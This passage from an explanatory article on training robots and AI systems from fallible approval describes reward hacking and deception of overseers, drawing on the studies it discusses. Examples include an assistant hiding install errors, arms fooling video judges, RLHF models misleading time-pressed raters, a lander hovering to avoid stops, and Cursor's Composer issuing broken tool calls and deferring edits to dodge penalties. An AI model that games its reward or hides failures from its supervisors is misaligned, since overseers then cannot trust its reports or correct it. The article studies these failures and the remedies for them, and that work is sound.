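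Their own examples involve an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that it never tried to install a program, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater seldom suspects a hidden error, training favours hiding errors. In the example of overjustification, a suspicious rater would take a short log to mean that the assistant had skipped the work, so it prints a long one that the rater would rather not read. A delivery robot might similarly stop at every kerb and turn its camera both ways to reassure the supervisor, although its other sensors had already found the road clear.

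Training works somewhat better when the software accounts for what the rater can and can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation task. The assistant learned the best behaviour in three, whereas ordinary training had failed in all four. In the fourth, it still hid errors because the rater's choices fit more than one set of goals, and even unlimited comparisons couldn't show which set was correct. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes about the part they can't see, and those beliefs differ from person to person.

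### Judges made of software

Many robotics researchers now replace the human rater with a model that scores video of the robot, and robots learn to exploit these models too. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots that learned to place the camera or the objects so that a model rated an unfinished task a success with high confidence. When versions of GPT-5 and Gemini did the scoring, many policies earned high scores but almost never completed the task.

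That kind of failure is easy to catch, because anyone who measures true success will find almost none. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a failure that is harder to catch. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on scores from a model called Robometer. The arm came to open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often. They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

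| Training signal | Opened the requested drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own record of the drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects digitally put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who checked only whether success had risen would have been satisfied with the second row. Robometer also looked accurate overall, because most failures were feeble attempts and it scored those low. But it scored opening the wrong drawer much higher, because that looks like progress. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces. Opening either drawer scored higher than a feeble attempt, so both outcomes became more common.

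In one set of simulated runs, Robometer's test for success accepted 73 percent of real successes and 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures. In the approval formula, h is therefore 0.73 and f is 0.89 for this kind of failure. Because h − f is negative, an arm's approval rate would fall if it switched from the wrong drawer to the right one.

In their remedy, shown in the last row, the software redraws the video before scoring an attempt and puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. The wrong drawer then appears as it was at the start, so the arm gets no credit for moving it. Like the white lines, this works by changing what the judge sees.

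### Does approval outrun correctness when people judge?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training language models to answer questions about long stories or write short programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that includes Christiano's. People working under a time limit approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the answers were hardly more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones.

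Later work casts doubt on part of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The model that scored the answers didn't receive the stories. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran one of the three set-ups with complete stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

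The original study still shows what can happen when a model has no way to be right and can only be persuasive. The grasping hand is in this position when p is low and q is high. The study is weaker evidence about well-designed training, in which the model has the information it needs. The lesson for robotics is probably to avoid training on approval in tasks that a robot's sensors or arm can't yet manage.

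### A lander that stays in the air

A robot can also satisfy its supervisor without deceiving them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human feedback at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains why robots that learn from overrides can satisfy the supervisor but fail the task. Its main example is Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. The supervisor has only an emergency stop, which ends the flight without showing what the lander should have done. In one version, the stop fires if the lander descends too fast near the ground. The software records −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step.

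Consider three ways of flying.

| Behaviour | Stops | Total recorded | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands gently | 0 | 0 | Done |
| Hovers | 0 | 0 | Not done |
| Drops fast towards the ground | 1 | −1 | Not done |

The record distinguishes the fast drop from landing and hovering, which both score zero. More flights wouldn't separate those two, because hovering never triggers a stop, however long it lasts. In practice, hovering may even score higher than landing. A lander that is still learning flies unsteadily, and if one in 20 of its landing attempts triggers a stop, landing averages −0.05 while hovering stays at 0.

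This happened with *RLIF* (2023), the method that Pronovost and colleagues used for comparison. *RLIF* takes its reward entirely from the expert's decisions about when to intervene, so designers do not have to define success. Trained this way, the lander avoided stops by staying away from the ground. Different training runs also produced quite different flights, because nothing in the record favoured one stop-free behaviour over another.

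### The set of behaviours with the fewest stops

To generalise the example, Pronovost and colleagues describe each behaviour by the share of time the robot spends in each combination of situation and action, with earlier steps counting for more. Each combination has some chance of triggering a stop. A behaviour's overall rate of stops is the average of these chances, weighted by the share of time spent in each combination.

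Because this is a weighted sum, mixing two behaviours mixes their stop rates in the same proportions. If neither landing nor hovering has any stops, a lander that does each half the time has none either. All possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and those with the fewest stops form one of its corners, edges or faces.

The range of behaviours that avoid stops depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops the robot whenever it departs from the best action, only the best behaviour avoids stops, but if the supervisor stops it for just one bad action in one situation, a huge range of behaviours does. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the difference in true performance between the best and worst behaviours that avoid them. When the difference is small, any robot that avoids stops also does the task well.

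The set includes only actions that can be part of a behaviour that never triggers a stop. A lander high above the ground can fall fast without being stopped at that moment, but if it is falling too fast to slow down in time, a later stop is unavoidable, so the set excludes that fall.

If a robot can behave in ways that the supervisor never stops, all of those behaviours have an approval rate of 100 percent, but their success rates could be anything from zero up. Unlike the tired or biased supervisors in earlier examples, the supervisor here can be alert and right every time. We still can't tell from the log whether the robot can land, because nobody asked the supervisor about hovering.

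### Choosing with a prior policy

The stops alone don't determine which behaviour in the set the robot adopts. Pronovost and colleagues use a prior policy for this, which the robot has before it learns from any stops. They trained theirs to imitate demonstrations. A useful prior steers the robot towards the landing pad, but badly.

Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the behaviour that minimises

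stops + ω × departure from the prior policy

The weight ω is small, 0.001 for the lander, so avoiding stops comes first and the prior matters only when actions avoid stops equally well. Suppose that at some height the prior gives descending a probability of 0.8 and holding altitude a probability of 0.05. RIFT in effect adds ω times the logarithm of an action's probability under the prior to the reward for that action. The logarithms are about −0.2 for descending and −3.0 for holding altitude, so hovering earns less than descending at every step. RLIF corresponds to a prior that gives all actions the same probability, so it doesn't favor descending over hovering.

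Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's ideal solution never has more stops than the prior policy, and has fewer unless the prior already had the minimum. This doesn't guarantee more landings, which no method could guarantee from stops alone. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing from the set suits every task, because whatever behaviour the rule picks, another member of the set does better on some task.

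The RIFT paper includes a test designed so that RIFT should fail. The prior had learned only from the stops, so it contained no information about landing beyond what they provided. It succeeded in nearly half its flights, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

### Weak, late and mistaken stops

In most tests, a simulated expert stopped the lander when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The wider the margin, the less informative the stops. *RLIF* did well with a narrow margin and worse as the margin widened, while RIFT improved on the prior across the range. RIFT's advantage was greatest when the stops were less informative and the prior was good. The pattern was similar for a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. On Half Cheetah, the *RLIF* policy bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

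Pronovost and colleagues then made the lander's supervisor slow or unreliable. The table gives a selection of the success rates.

| Supervisor | *RLIF* | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 80% of good flights | 47% | 92% |
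| Needlessly stops 99% of them | 59% | 61% |

The *RLIF* figures are often uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way, so small differences between them mean little. RIFT's figures vary much less, and they drop substantially only when the supervisor needlessly stops nearly every flight.

Pronovost and colleagues explain why missed stops do so little harm. If the supervisor misses 80 percent of them at random, the average penalty for a dangerous step shrinks from −1 to −0.2, which is still worse than 0. A needless stop does more damage because it ends the flight, so the lander gets no experience of what would have come next.

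This robustness depends on the mistakes being random. A person who overlooks failures usually overlooks the same ones again, such as those hidden behind a parked van. Those failures then go unpenalised, however many flights the person watches. In another experiment, where the supervisor's stops depended only on the lander's horizontal movement, RIFT sometimes flew into the ground because that was never penalised.

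A supervisor who is consistently too strict can be less of a problem. In another test, the stop fired at descent speeds that the expert used when landing. With RIFT, the lander learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and it sometimes circled back to try again when its first attempt failed.

Treating an emergency stop as the end of the task, as a programmer naturally might, cuts off every reward the lander could have earned later. In a test where stops carried no penalty, this was enough to teach the lander to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues therefore had the software estimate the value of the rest of the flight as if the stop hadn't happened.

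Every supervisor in these experiments was a computer program. Pronovost and colleagues say that simulation suited testing the theory because they couldn't control precisely when a person would intervene. People might well break the tie between landing and hovering, since a hovering lander would annoy them, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when a robot stops making progress. But behaviour that looks like progress, such as drifting slowly around the pad, could then replace hovering.

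The results also depend on a useful prior policy. A delivery robot that already crosses most roads reasonably well has one, but a robot facing a kind of crossing that nobody has demonstrated may not. Its designers most need to know whether it can cope with crossings like these.

### Training on what users accept

Companies already train software on the responses of people at work. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, has described two such systems on its website.

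Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on accepted and rejected suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

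0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

Tab resembles a robot that learns when to ask for approval. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer, which helps somebody trying to concentrate. But the acceptance rate measures whether programmers took the suggested code, and they may take it without checking that it works, just as users of coding agents approve commands without checking them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no gaming by Tab.

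Cursor found Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, gaming its reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can produce a new version of the model every five hours. Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. The training software originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

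The log of the delivery robot with 80 unanswered requests had a similar gap because of the supervisor's workload, whereas Composer's own behaviour determined which examples were missing. Suppose a model would succeed at 60 tasks in 100 and issues a broken call on 30 of the other 40. If those 30 are left out, the record shows 60 successes in 70 tasks, or 86 percent. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

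In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. This behaviour is harder to recognise than a broken call because asking is often the right thing to do. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and say it would have dropped steeply if they hadn't changed the reward. After the change, the share stabilised.

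They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulated test, because people trying to get something done complain when it goes wrong. Their comparison of versions offers some support for this. After training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether someone accepted it, since people tend to remove code that breaks, but it still misses faults that nobody has found.

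### What a robot can influence when its skills stay fixed

The hand, the drawer-opening arm and the lander all changed how they moved, whereas a competence-aware system of the kind Basich and colleagues designed learns only which level of autonomy to use. Its engineers decide how it crosses a road or opens a door, so it can't discover that blocking a camera earns approval unless they have listed blocking the camera as an action.

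A delivery robot's planner also has much less room to exploit a mistake, because it chooses among only a few routes and four levels of autonomy, which an engineer could inspect one by one. An arm in training can try millions of slightly different movements, and some of them may happen to fool the judge.

But the planner still decides which situations the robot enters. Suppose two crosswalks lead to the same building and the robot crosses under live supervision. The supervisor can see one crosswalk well, but a hedge hides most of the other. As in the driving example, supervision costs 1, an override costs another 10, and the model leaves out the cost of failures.

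| | Open crosswalk | Crosswalk behind the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings that would fail if nobody interfered | 5% | 15% |
| Share of those that the supervisor stops | 90% | 10% |
| Override rate | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected cost of a crossing | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Failures that go ahead | 0.5% | 13.5% |

If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot will cross behind the hedge, where 27 times as many crossings go wrong. It has learned nothing new about crossing roads, and its estimate of the override rate is correct at both places. It chooses that route because its model assigns no penalty to failures the supervisor doesn't see. Over time, the robot also collects most of its experience where its supervisor sees least.

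The robot can also influence when it asks for approval. Suppose 80 percent of the actions it requests would succeed, and its supervisor approves 97 percent of those at any hour. The supervisor approves 10 percent of the failing actions in the morning and 90 percent by the end of the shift, so the overall approval rate rises from about 80 percent to about 96 percent. If refusals delay the robot and its planner accounts for the hour, it will tend to save its requests for the end of the shift, when 18 requests in 100 lead to an approved failure, compared with 2 in the morning. For the same reason, a contextual competence-aware system could end up overtaking more often when its supervisor is tired.

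Asking can also become a way to avoid blame, as it did for Composer. If designers penalise a robot for failing when it acts alone but not for asking, it can minimise its penalties by asking about everything. Basich and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for using the supervisor's time. If that penalty is too small, the robot will ask more often than it needs to, which may tire the supervisor and make later approvals less informative.

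## Estimating success from unreliable approvals

Suppose a supervisor approves 95 percent of a delivery robot's requests to cross a road, including every request that would succeed. The robot may be good, with a supervisor who catches half of its bad requests, or poor, with a supervisor who catches only a tenth of them.

| Per 1,000 requests | Good robot (s = 0.9, h = 1, f = 0.5) | Poor robot (s = 0.5, h = 1, f = 0.9) |
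|---|---|---|
| Approved, would succeed | 900 | 500 |
| Approved, would fail | 50 | 450 |
| Refused, would fail | 50 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of approved crossings that succeed | 94.7% | 52.6% |

Each answer has a 95 percent chance of being a yes for either robot, so the poor robot and the good one are equally likely to produce any given log of independent answers. More answers would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise but leave s as uncertain as before. Estimating s from one supervisor's approvals requires additional facts or assumptions about h and f.

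Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, reach the same result for medical tests by counting unknowns. A single fallible test gives one number, the share of patients who test positive, but that number depends on three unknowns: how common the disease is, how often the test misses it, and how often healthy patients test positive.

Checking outcomes distinguishes the two robots. If somebody checks 20 randomly chosen approved crossings, about 19 will have succeeded with the good robot and 10 or 11 with the poor one. With the poor robot, the chance of finding no failures in just ten checks is about 1 in 600.

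The audit can only narrow s to a 5-point range, because nobody knows how the refused crossings would have gone. With the good robot, 90 percent of all requests were approved and successful. The refused 5 percent could add at most 5 points, so s is between 90 and 95 percent. For the poor robot, s is between 50 and 55 percent.

### Finding blind spots from noisy labels

If nobody can check outcomes, a robot can still compare several fallible labels for the same situation. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) applies this to software agents that learn in a simulator and then act in a world the simulator only partly represents. Its example is a self-driving car whose simulator has no ambulances. On a real road, the car would confidently keep going when it should pull over, because it can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without.

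A blind spot is a situation, as the agent perceives it, that covers at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. The agent learns to predict where its blind spots are and asks for help there. It doesn't try to learn a better action for them, since no single action suits both streets.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five kinds of feedback. Their supervisor was a computer program that knew the best action in every real situation.

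| Feedback | What the agent learns | Bias or ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in random situations | Whether its action is acceptable | None from the choice of situations, but people rarely give feedback this way |
| Supervisor's actions in random situations | Whether the supervisor would act differently | A different action may be just as good |
| Demonstrations | Where its choices differ from the supervisor's during a whole task | The same ambiguity, and only situations that a good performer enters |
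| Demonstrations with a review | Which of those differences were unacceptable | Only situations that a good performer enters |
| Corrections | Where the supervisor stops it during a task | Only situations it enters under supervision; silence counts as approval |

The feature that the agent can't perceive is another source of noise for all five. Ten "acceptable" labels for a street don't prove that it's safe, because there may have been no ambulance on those ten occasions.

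To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the true answers and the error rates together:

1. For each situation, average the labels to get a first guess. Three "unacceptable" labels out of ten give a 30 percent chance of a blind spot.
2. Treat these guesses as true. Estimate how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe situations each produce an "unacceptable" label.
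3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each situation is a blind spot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 finds that 10 percent of situations are blind spots, and that "unacceptable" makes up 40 percent of the labels from blind spots and 5 percent of those from safe situations. The situation with three "unacceptable" labels out of ten then has about a 70 percent chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would classify it as safe.

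In this study, direct verdicts or corrections never label a safe situation "unacceptable", so the researchers fixed the rate of these false alarms at zero. A single "unacceptable" label then proves that a blind spot exists. This wouldn't work with a nervous safety driver, who sometimes stops a car that was doing fine.

The last step is to train an ordinary classifier on the combined labels, so the agent can also predict blind spots in situations it has never visited. This assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as the size or colour of an emergency vehicle.

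### Results in two games

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" version adds bad fruit that the agent should avoid but can't recognise. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes. The "real" version adds copper pipes that the bird should approach at a low height, but the agent can't perceive what a pipe is made of. In either game, the agent loses 100 points for a serious mistake.

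The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the agent finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms. In Catcher, with a strict supervisor who accepted only the best action, labels from random situations gave scores above 0.99, while demonstrations and corrections gave scores below 0.5. With a lenient supervisor, corrections scored 0.64 in situations the agent had labels for, while demonstrations scored 0.21.

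The Dawid-Skene method clearly beat a majority vote on the random labels, because most labels were "acceptable" and the vote marked nearly everything safe. On demonstrations from the lenient supervisor, it did no better than the vote. Although the method can correct noisy labels, it can't supply labels for places nobody visited.

In FlappyBird, the researchers let the agent ask for help wherever it predicted a blind spot.

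| How the agent learned when to ask | Score, strict supervisor | Share of steps it asked | Score, lenient supervisor | Share of steps it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with a review | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |

With corrections from the lenient supervisor, the agent closed more than half of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking at only one step in seven. With the reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than never asking, even though every verdict in the review was correct. The supervisor had shown the bird flying low at the start, and the review found that flying higher was still acceptable at that point. The agent therefore stopped asking, flew high, and reached dangerous positions for which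 it had no labels.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that a robot can use feedback with certain kinds of noise to learn where to ask for help. But their supervisor never got tired or clicked "approve" without looking, and the noise came mainly from what the agent couldn't perceive. They also pooled the labels for each situation rather than estimating each supervisor's error rates. If one supervisor approves everything at a crosswalk, all the labels there are the same, so the method has no disagreement to learn from.

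A crosswalk counts as a blind spot whether the robot fails there once in 1,000 attempts or every time, so a blind spot map also doesn't show success rates.

### What three supervisors can reveal

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method designed for patient records, where several clinicians may assess the same patient and nobody knows the right answer. With a robot, the equivalent is several supervisors answering the same request.

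Two supervisors aren't enough, because there are five unknowns (s, and an h and f for each supervisor) and their combined answers supply only three independent numbers. With three supervisors, there are seven unknowns and seven numbers, so the equations can have a solution. Walter and Irwig describe a way to use only two supervisors, in which both judge cases from two populations, such as two crosswalks with different success rates. That gives six unknowns and six numbers, but it assumes that each supervisor is equally accurate at both crosswalks.

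In their main example, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. Missing a case is like approving an action that would fail, so a reader's miss rate corresponds to f.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Miss rate, final estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
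| False alarm rate, final estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The majority found the condition in 76 men, and reader 1 missed 11 of them, or 14.5 percent. But the majority may be wrong too. For example, only reader 1 found the condition in another 23 men. At the starting error rates, each of these men has about an 11 percent chance of having it, so together they count as two or three cases that the other readers missed. Doing the same calculation for every pattern of answers raises the estimate of reader 1's miss rate to about 17 percent after one round, and more rounds raise it to 23.5 percent.

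These estimates are rough. The standard errors of the miss rates are 11 to 17 percentage points, because fewer than 100 of the men probably had the condition. A robot that seldom fails would provide even fewer failures from which to estimate its supervisors' f.

The method also needs supervisors who do better than chance, so h must be greater than f. The X-ray data would fit equally well if about 95 percent of the men had the condition and the readers were nearly always wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states the general rule that swapping the two true answers, along with the error rates, leaves the data unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide which version is right. Robometer, the model that preferred the wrong drawer, would not meet the better-than-chance requirement.

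Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) prove in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the error rates can be recovered under a milder condition. They divide the workers into three groups, and only each group's average has to beat chance. They calculate the starting point for the Dawid-Skene steps by another method, because a bad first guess can make those steps settle on a wrong answer.

Supervisors who are only slightly better than chance satisfy the condition but are of little practical use. If two independent supervisors had the rates from Anthropic's experiment (h = 0.97, f = 0.864) and the robot would succeed 90 percent of the time, both would approve 92.1 percent of requests, compared with 92.0 percent if their answers were unrelated. It would take about 6,000 requests just to detect that difference.

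With better supervisors, Dawid-Skene has a clear advantage over a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates annotators who missed one kind of item more often than they falsely reported it. With three annotators per item, Dawid-Skene got 88.1 percent right, compared with 79.4 percent for a majority vote. Supervisors who approve too readily also make one type of error more often than the other.

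### Three supervisors and one camera

The most doubtful assumption is that supervisors make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests this is plausible for advisers who haven't communicated or who use separate sources of information. Remote supervisors of the same robot may never talk to each other, but they all watch the same video.

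Suppose three supervisors each judge 1,000 crossings through the robot's camera.

| Type of crossing | Number | What each supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 900 | Approves |
| Would fail, with the danger in view | 20 | Refuses nine times in ten |
| Would fail, with the danger hidden behind a parked van | 80 | Approves |

The hidden failures get three approvals each, like the successes. The Dawid-Skene method therefore puts them in the same group and estimates that s is 98 percent and each supervisor's f is 10 percent. In fact, s is 90 percent and f is 82 percent. Adding a hundred more supervisors who watch the same video would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

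Suppose a fourth supervisor stands at the crosswalk and refuses all 80 of the hidden failures. Because the other three approved them, the method estimates that the fourth supervisor needlessly refuses about 8 percent of good crossings. Walter and Irwig warn that when some observers share their errors, a more accurate colleague can look less skilled. They also describe a test for shared errors that works with four or more observers. That test would not detect the shared errors here, because the wrong explanation fits the answers perfectly.

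*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) models dependence between classifiers by grouping those that rely on the same hidden factor, so three supervisors who share one camera would no longer count as three separate opinions. But grouping them doesn't recover what the camera missed. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) cites a proof that, without assumptions about how errors depend on each other, no way of combining labels can guarantee a better result than the most accurate labeller alone, since there is nothing to gain if all the labellers are identical.

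### Planted queries

A designer can avoid these assumptions by paying for information that the approvals don't contain. The main options differ in what they measure.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted queries with known answers | The supervisor's h and f | Prepared cases and the supervisor's time | Failures unlike the planted ones |
| Random outcome audits | How approved actions turned out | Somebody has to check each sampled action | Refused actions, and failures that are rare, delayed or hard to define |
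| Competence model trained on failures | A prediction for each situation | Many labelled outcomes or an extra sensor | Unfamiliar causes of failure |

Drills with planted failures, like Anthropic's dangerous commands, measure f, and planted crossings that went well measure h. A robot company can then rearrange the approval formula:

s = (a − f) / (h − f)

This correction works for any supervisor whose h and f differ, and, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* points out, it doesn't require supervisors to make independent errors. But when h and f are close, it magnifies any error in the estimate of f. Suppose we know that h = 1 and plant 100 failures to estimate f. For the good robot's supervisor, whose f is 0.5, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, which puts s between 88 and 92 percent. For the poor robot's supervisor, whose f is 0.9, the margin is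 only about 6 points, but the formula gives anything from 69 percent down to a negative number.

Planted queries therefore work well for detecting that a supervisor isn't paying attention, but poorly for estimating the robot's success rate from that supervisor's approvals. They also take time to collect. If one request in 50 is a planted failure, collecting 100 of them takes 5,000 requests. Planting them more often would be faster, but the supervisor would start to expect them.

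The company also needs separate estimates for a supervisor's alert and tired hours. The planted cases have to resemble the robot's real failures, including the ones nobody has recorded yet. A clip in which a van visibly brakes won't measure how often the supervisor misses a van that isn't visible on camera.

### Checking what happened

Random outcome audits work however inattentive the supervisor is. With 100 audited crossings, the poor robot's s would lie between about 41 and 64 percent, which is far more useful than the estimate from the planted queries. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) similarly found that combining a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones helps. Here, the approval log shows how often the robot gets permission, and the audit shows how often approved crossings succeed.

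The sample has to be random, because a company that investigates only complaints and crashes will miss the failures nobody reported. It should also sample each kind of situation separately, or good results at a thousand easy crossings could hide poor performance at one junction. Refused actions have no outcome to check, but replaying them in simulation can partly make up for this, as it does for Waymo's takeovers.

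Audits must be large to catch rare failures. If one approved crossing in 1,000 fails, an audit of 100 will find no failures about 90 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need to audit about 3,000 approved crossings and find no failures.

A customer may discover a failure, such as a broken item, days after the robot has recorded a successful delivery. The designer should treat the outcome as unknown until the time for complaints has passed. Counting it as a success before then would make the newest software look better than the old, because customers have had less time to report its failures.

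Some failures are also hard to define. The school bus incident in Austin involved no collision, so the company needs to decide in advance whether a traffic violation or a van that had to brake hard counts as a failure.

AI models are also unreliable checkers, though companies may want to use them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell from recordings if each of 2,197 attempts by robot arms had succeeded. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60.

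In the approval formula, a score of 0.77 corresponds to an h − f of 0.54, and a score of 0.60 to an h − f of 0.20. The best model is therefore much better at judging success than Anthropic's testers were at judging commands, but on assembly it would be another weak supervisor. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of the three alone, but the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly.

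Newer models may do better, but the evidence they receive also matters. Navasardyan and colleagues raised the best model's average score by 2.3 points just by cropping the video to the part of the scene that decided the outcome. Some of the original datasets also recorded force or sound, which might show whether two parts had touched, but the study didn't use that data.

Auditors shouldn't treat a fallible check as perfect. Walter and Irwig note that if the reference test makes mistakes, the test being compared with it looks worse than it is. An auditor's mistake could therefore make a supervisor who correctly approved a success appear to have approved a failure.

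### Robots that learn from their own failures

An audit describes past actions, but a competence-aware system has to choose a level of autonomy before it acts, so it must predict whether it will succeed. Some robots learn to make that prediction from outcomes. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a robot that learns when its own perception is likely to be wrong.

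A robot might estimate the distance to obstacles from a pair of ordinary cameras. A more accurate sensor, such as a lidar, measures the same distances, and the software records each large disagreement as an error. A neural network then learns to predict these errors from the camera images alone, so only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor. The robot can find some errors without that sensor by comparing an early estimate with a later, better one of the same thing.

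These labels don't depend on a supervisor's approval, so habit and fatigue can't distort them. But the method records only errors that the better sensor or the later estimate reveals. If a robot measures every distance correctly but misjudges whether a driver will stop, the method records no error, because the robot's perception was correct. The network is also less reliable on unfamiliar images, and Rabiee and Biswas say that it needs retraining when the perception software changes.

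Perception errors matter only if they lead to failures, and serious failures are too rare to teach a network much from raw images. Rabiee and colleagues therefore use two networks. One finds the parts of an image where the robot is likely to misjudge distance, and the other learns which of those errors tend to precede a failure, such as a collision or getting stuck. The method still relies on some human labels, because a person recorded the failures in the training data, but noticing a collision is much easier than predicting one.

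They compared this robot with one that counts its past failures on each stretch of a route and avoids the bad stretches.

| Test in a new environment | Tasks completed, failure prediction | Tasks completed, counting past failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 97 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Whole floor of a building, real robot | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

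The robot that counts failures has to fail first, whereas the robot that predicts them can recognise a similar hazard in a place it has never visited. The simulated test is stronger evidence than the tests with the real robot, which were small. The networks correctly predicted each type of failure more than 70 percent of the time. Most of their errors involved hazards that looked very different from those in the training data.

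*SAFE* (2025) applies the same idea to general-purpose robot arms. It describes a detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector uses the model's internal signals during an attempt to estimate whether the attempt is failing. In simulation, it gave a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one about 81 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 78 percent on new ones. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

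Collecting the labels takes many attempts. For the tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 attempts in all. That is feasible when a failure means a dropped pot, but nobody could safely collect 30 failed attempts to cross traffic.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also from 2025, addresses how to predict failure before an attempt ends. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, its method looks for unfamiliar situations and uncertain actions, and needs only successful attempts to set its alarm. This avoids the need to collect failures, but a robot can also fail smoothly in a situation that looks familiar. *SAFE* raises the opposite concern, that a general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks it can do well.

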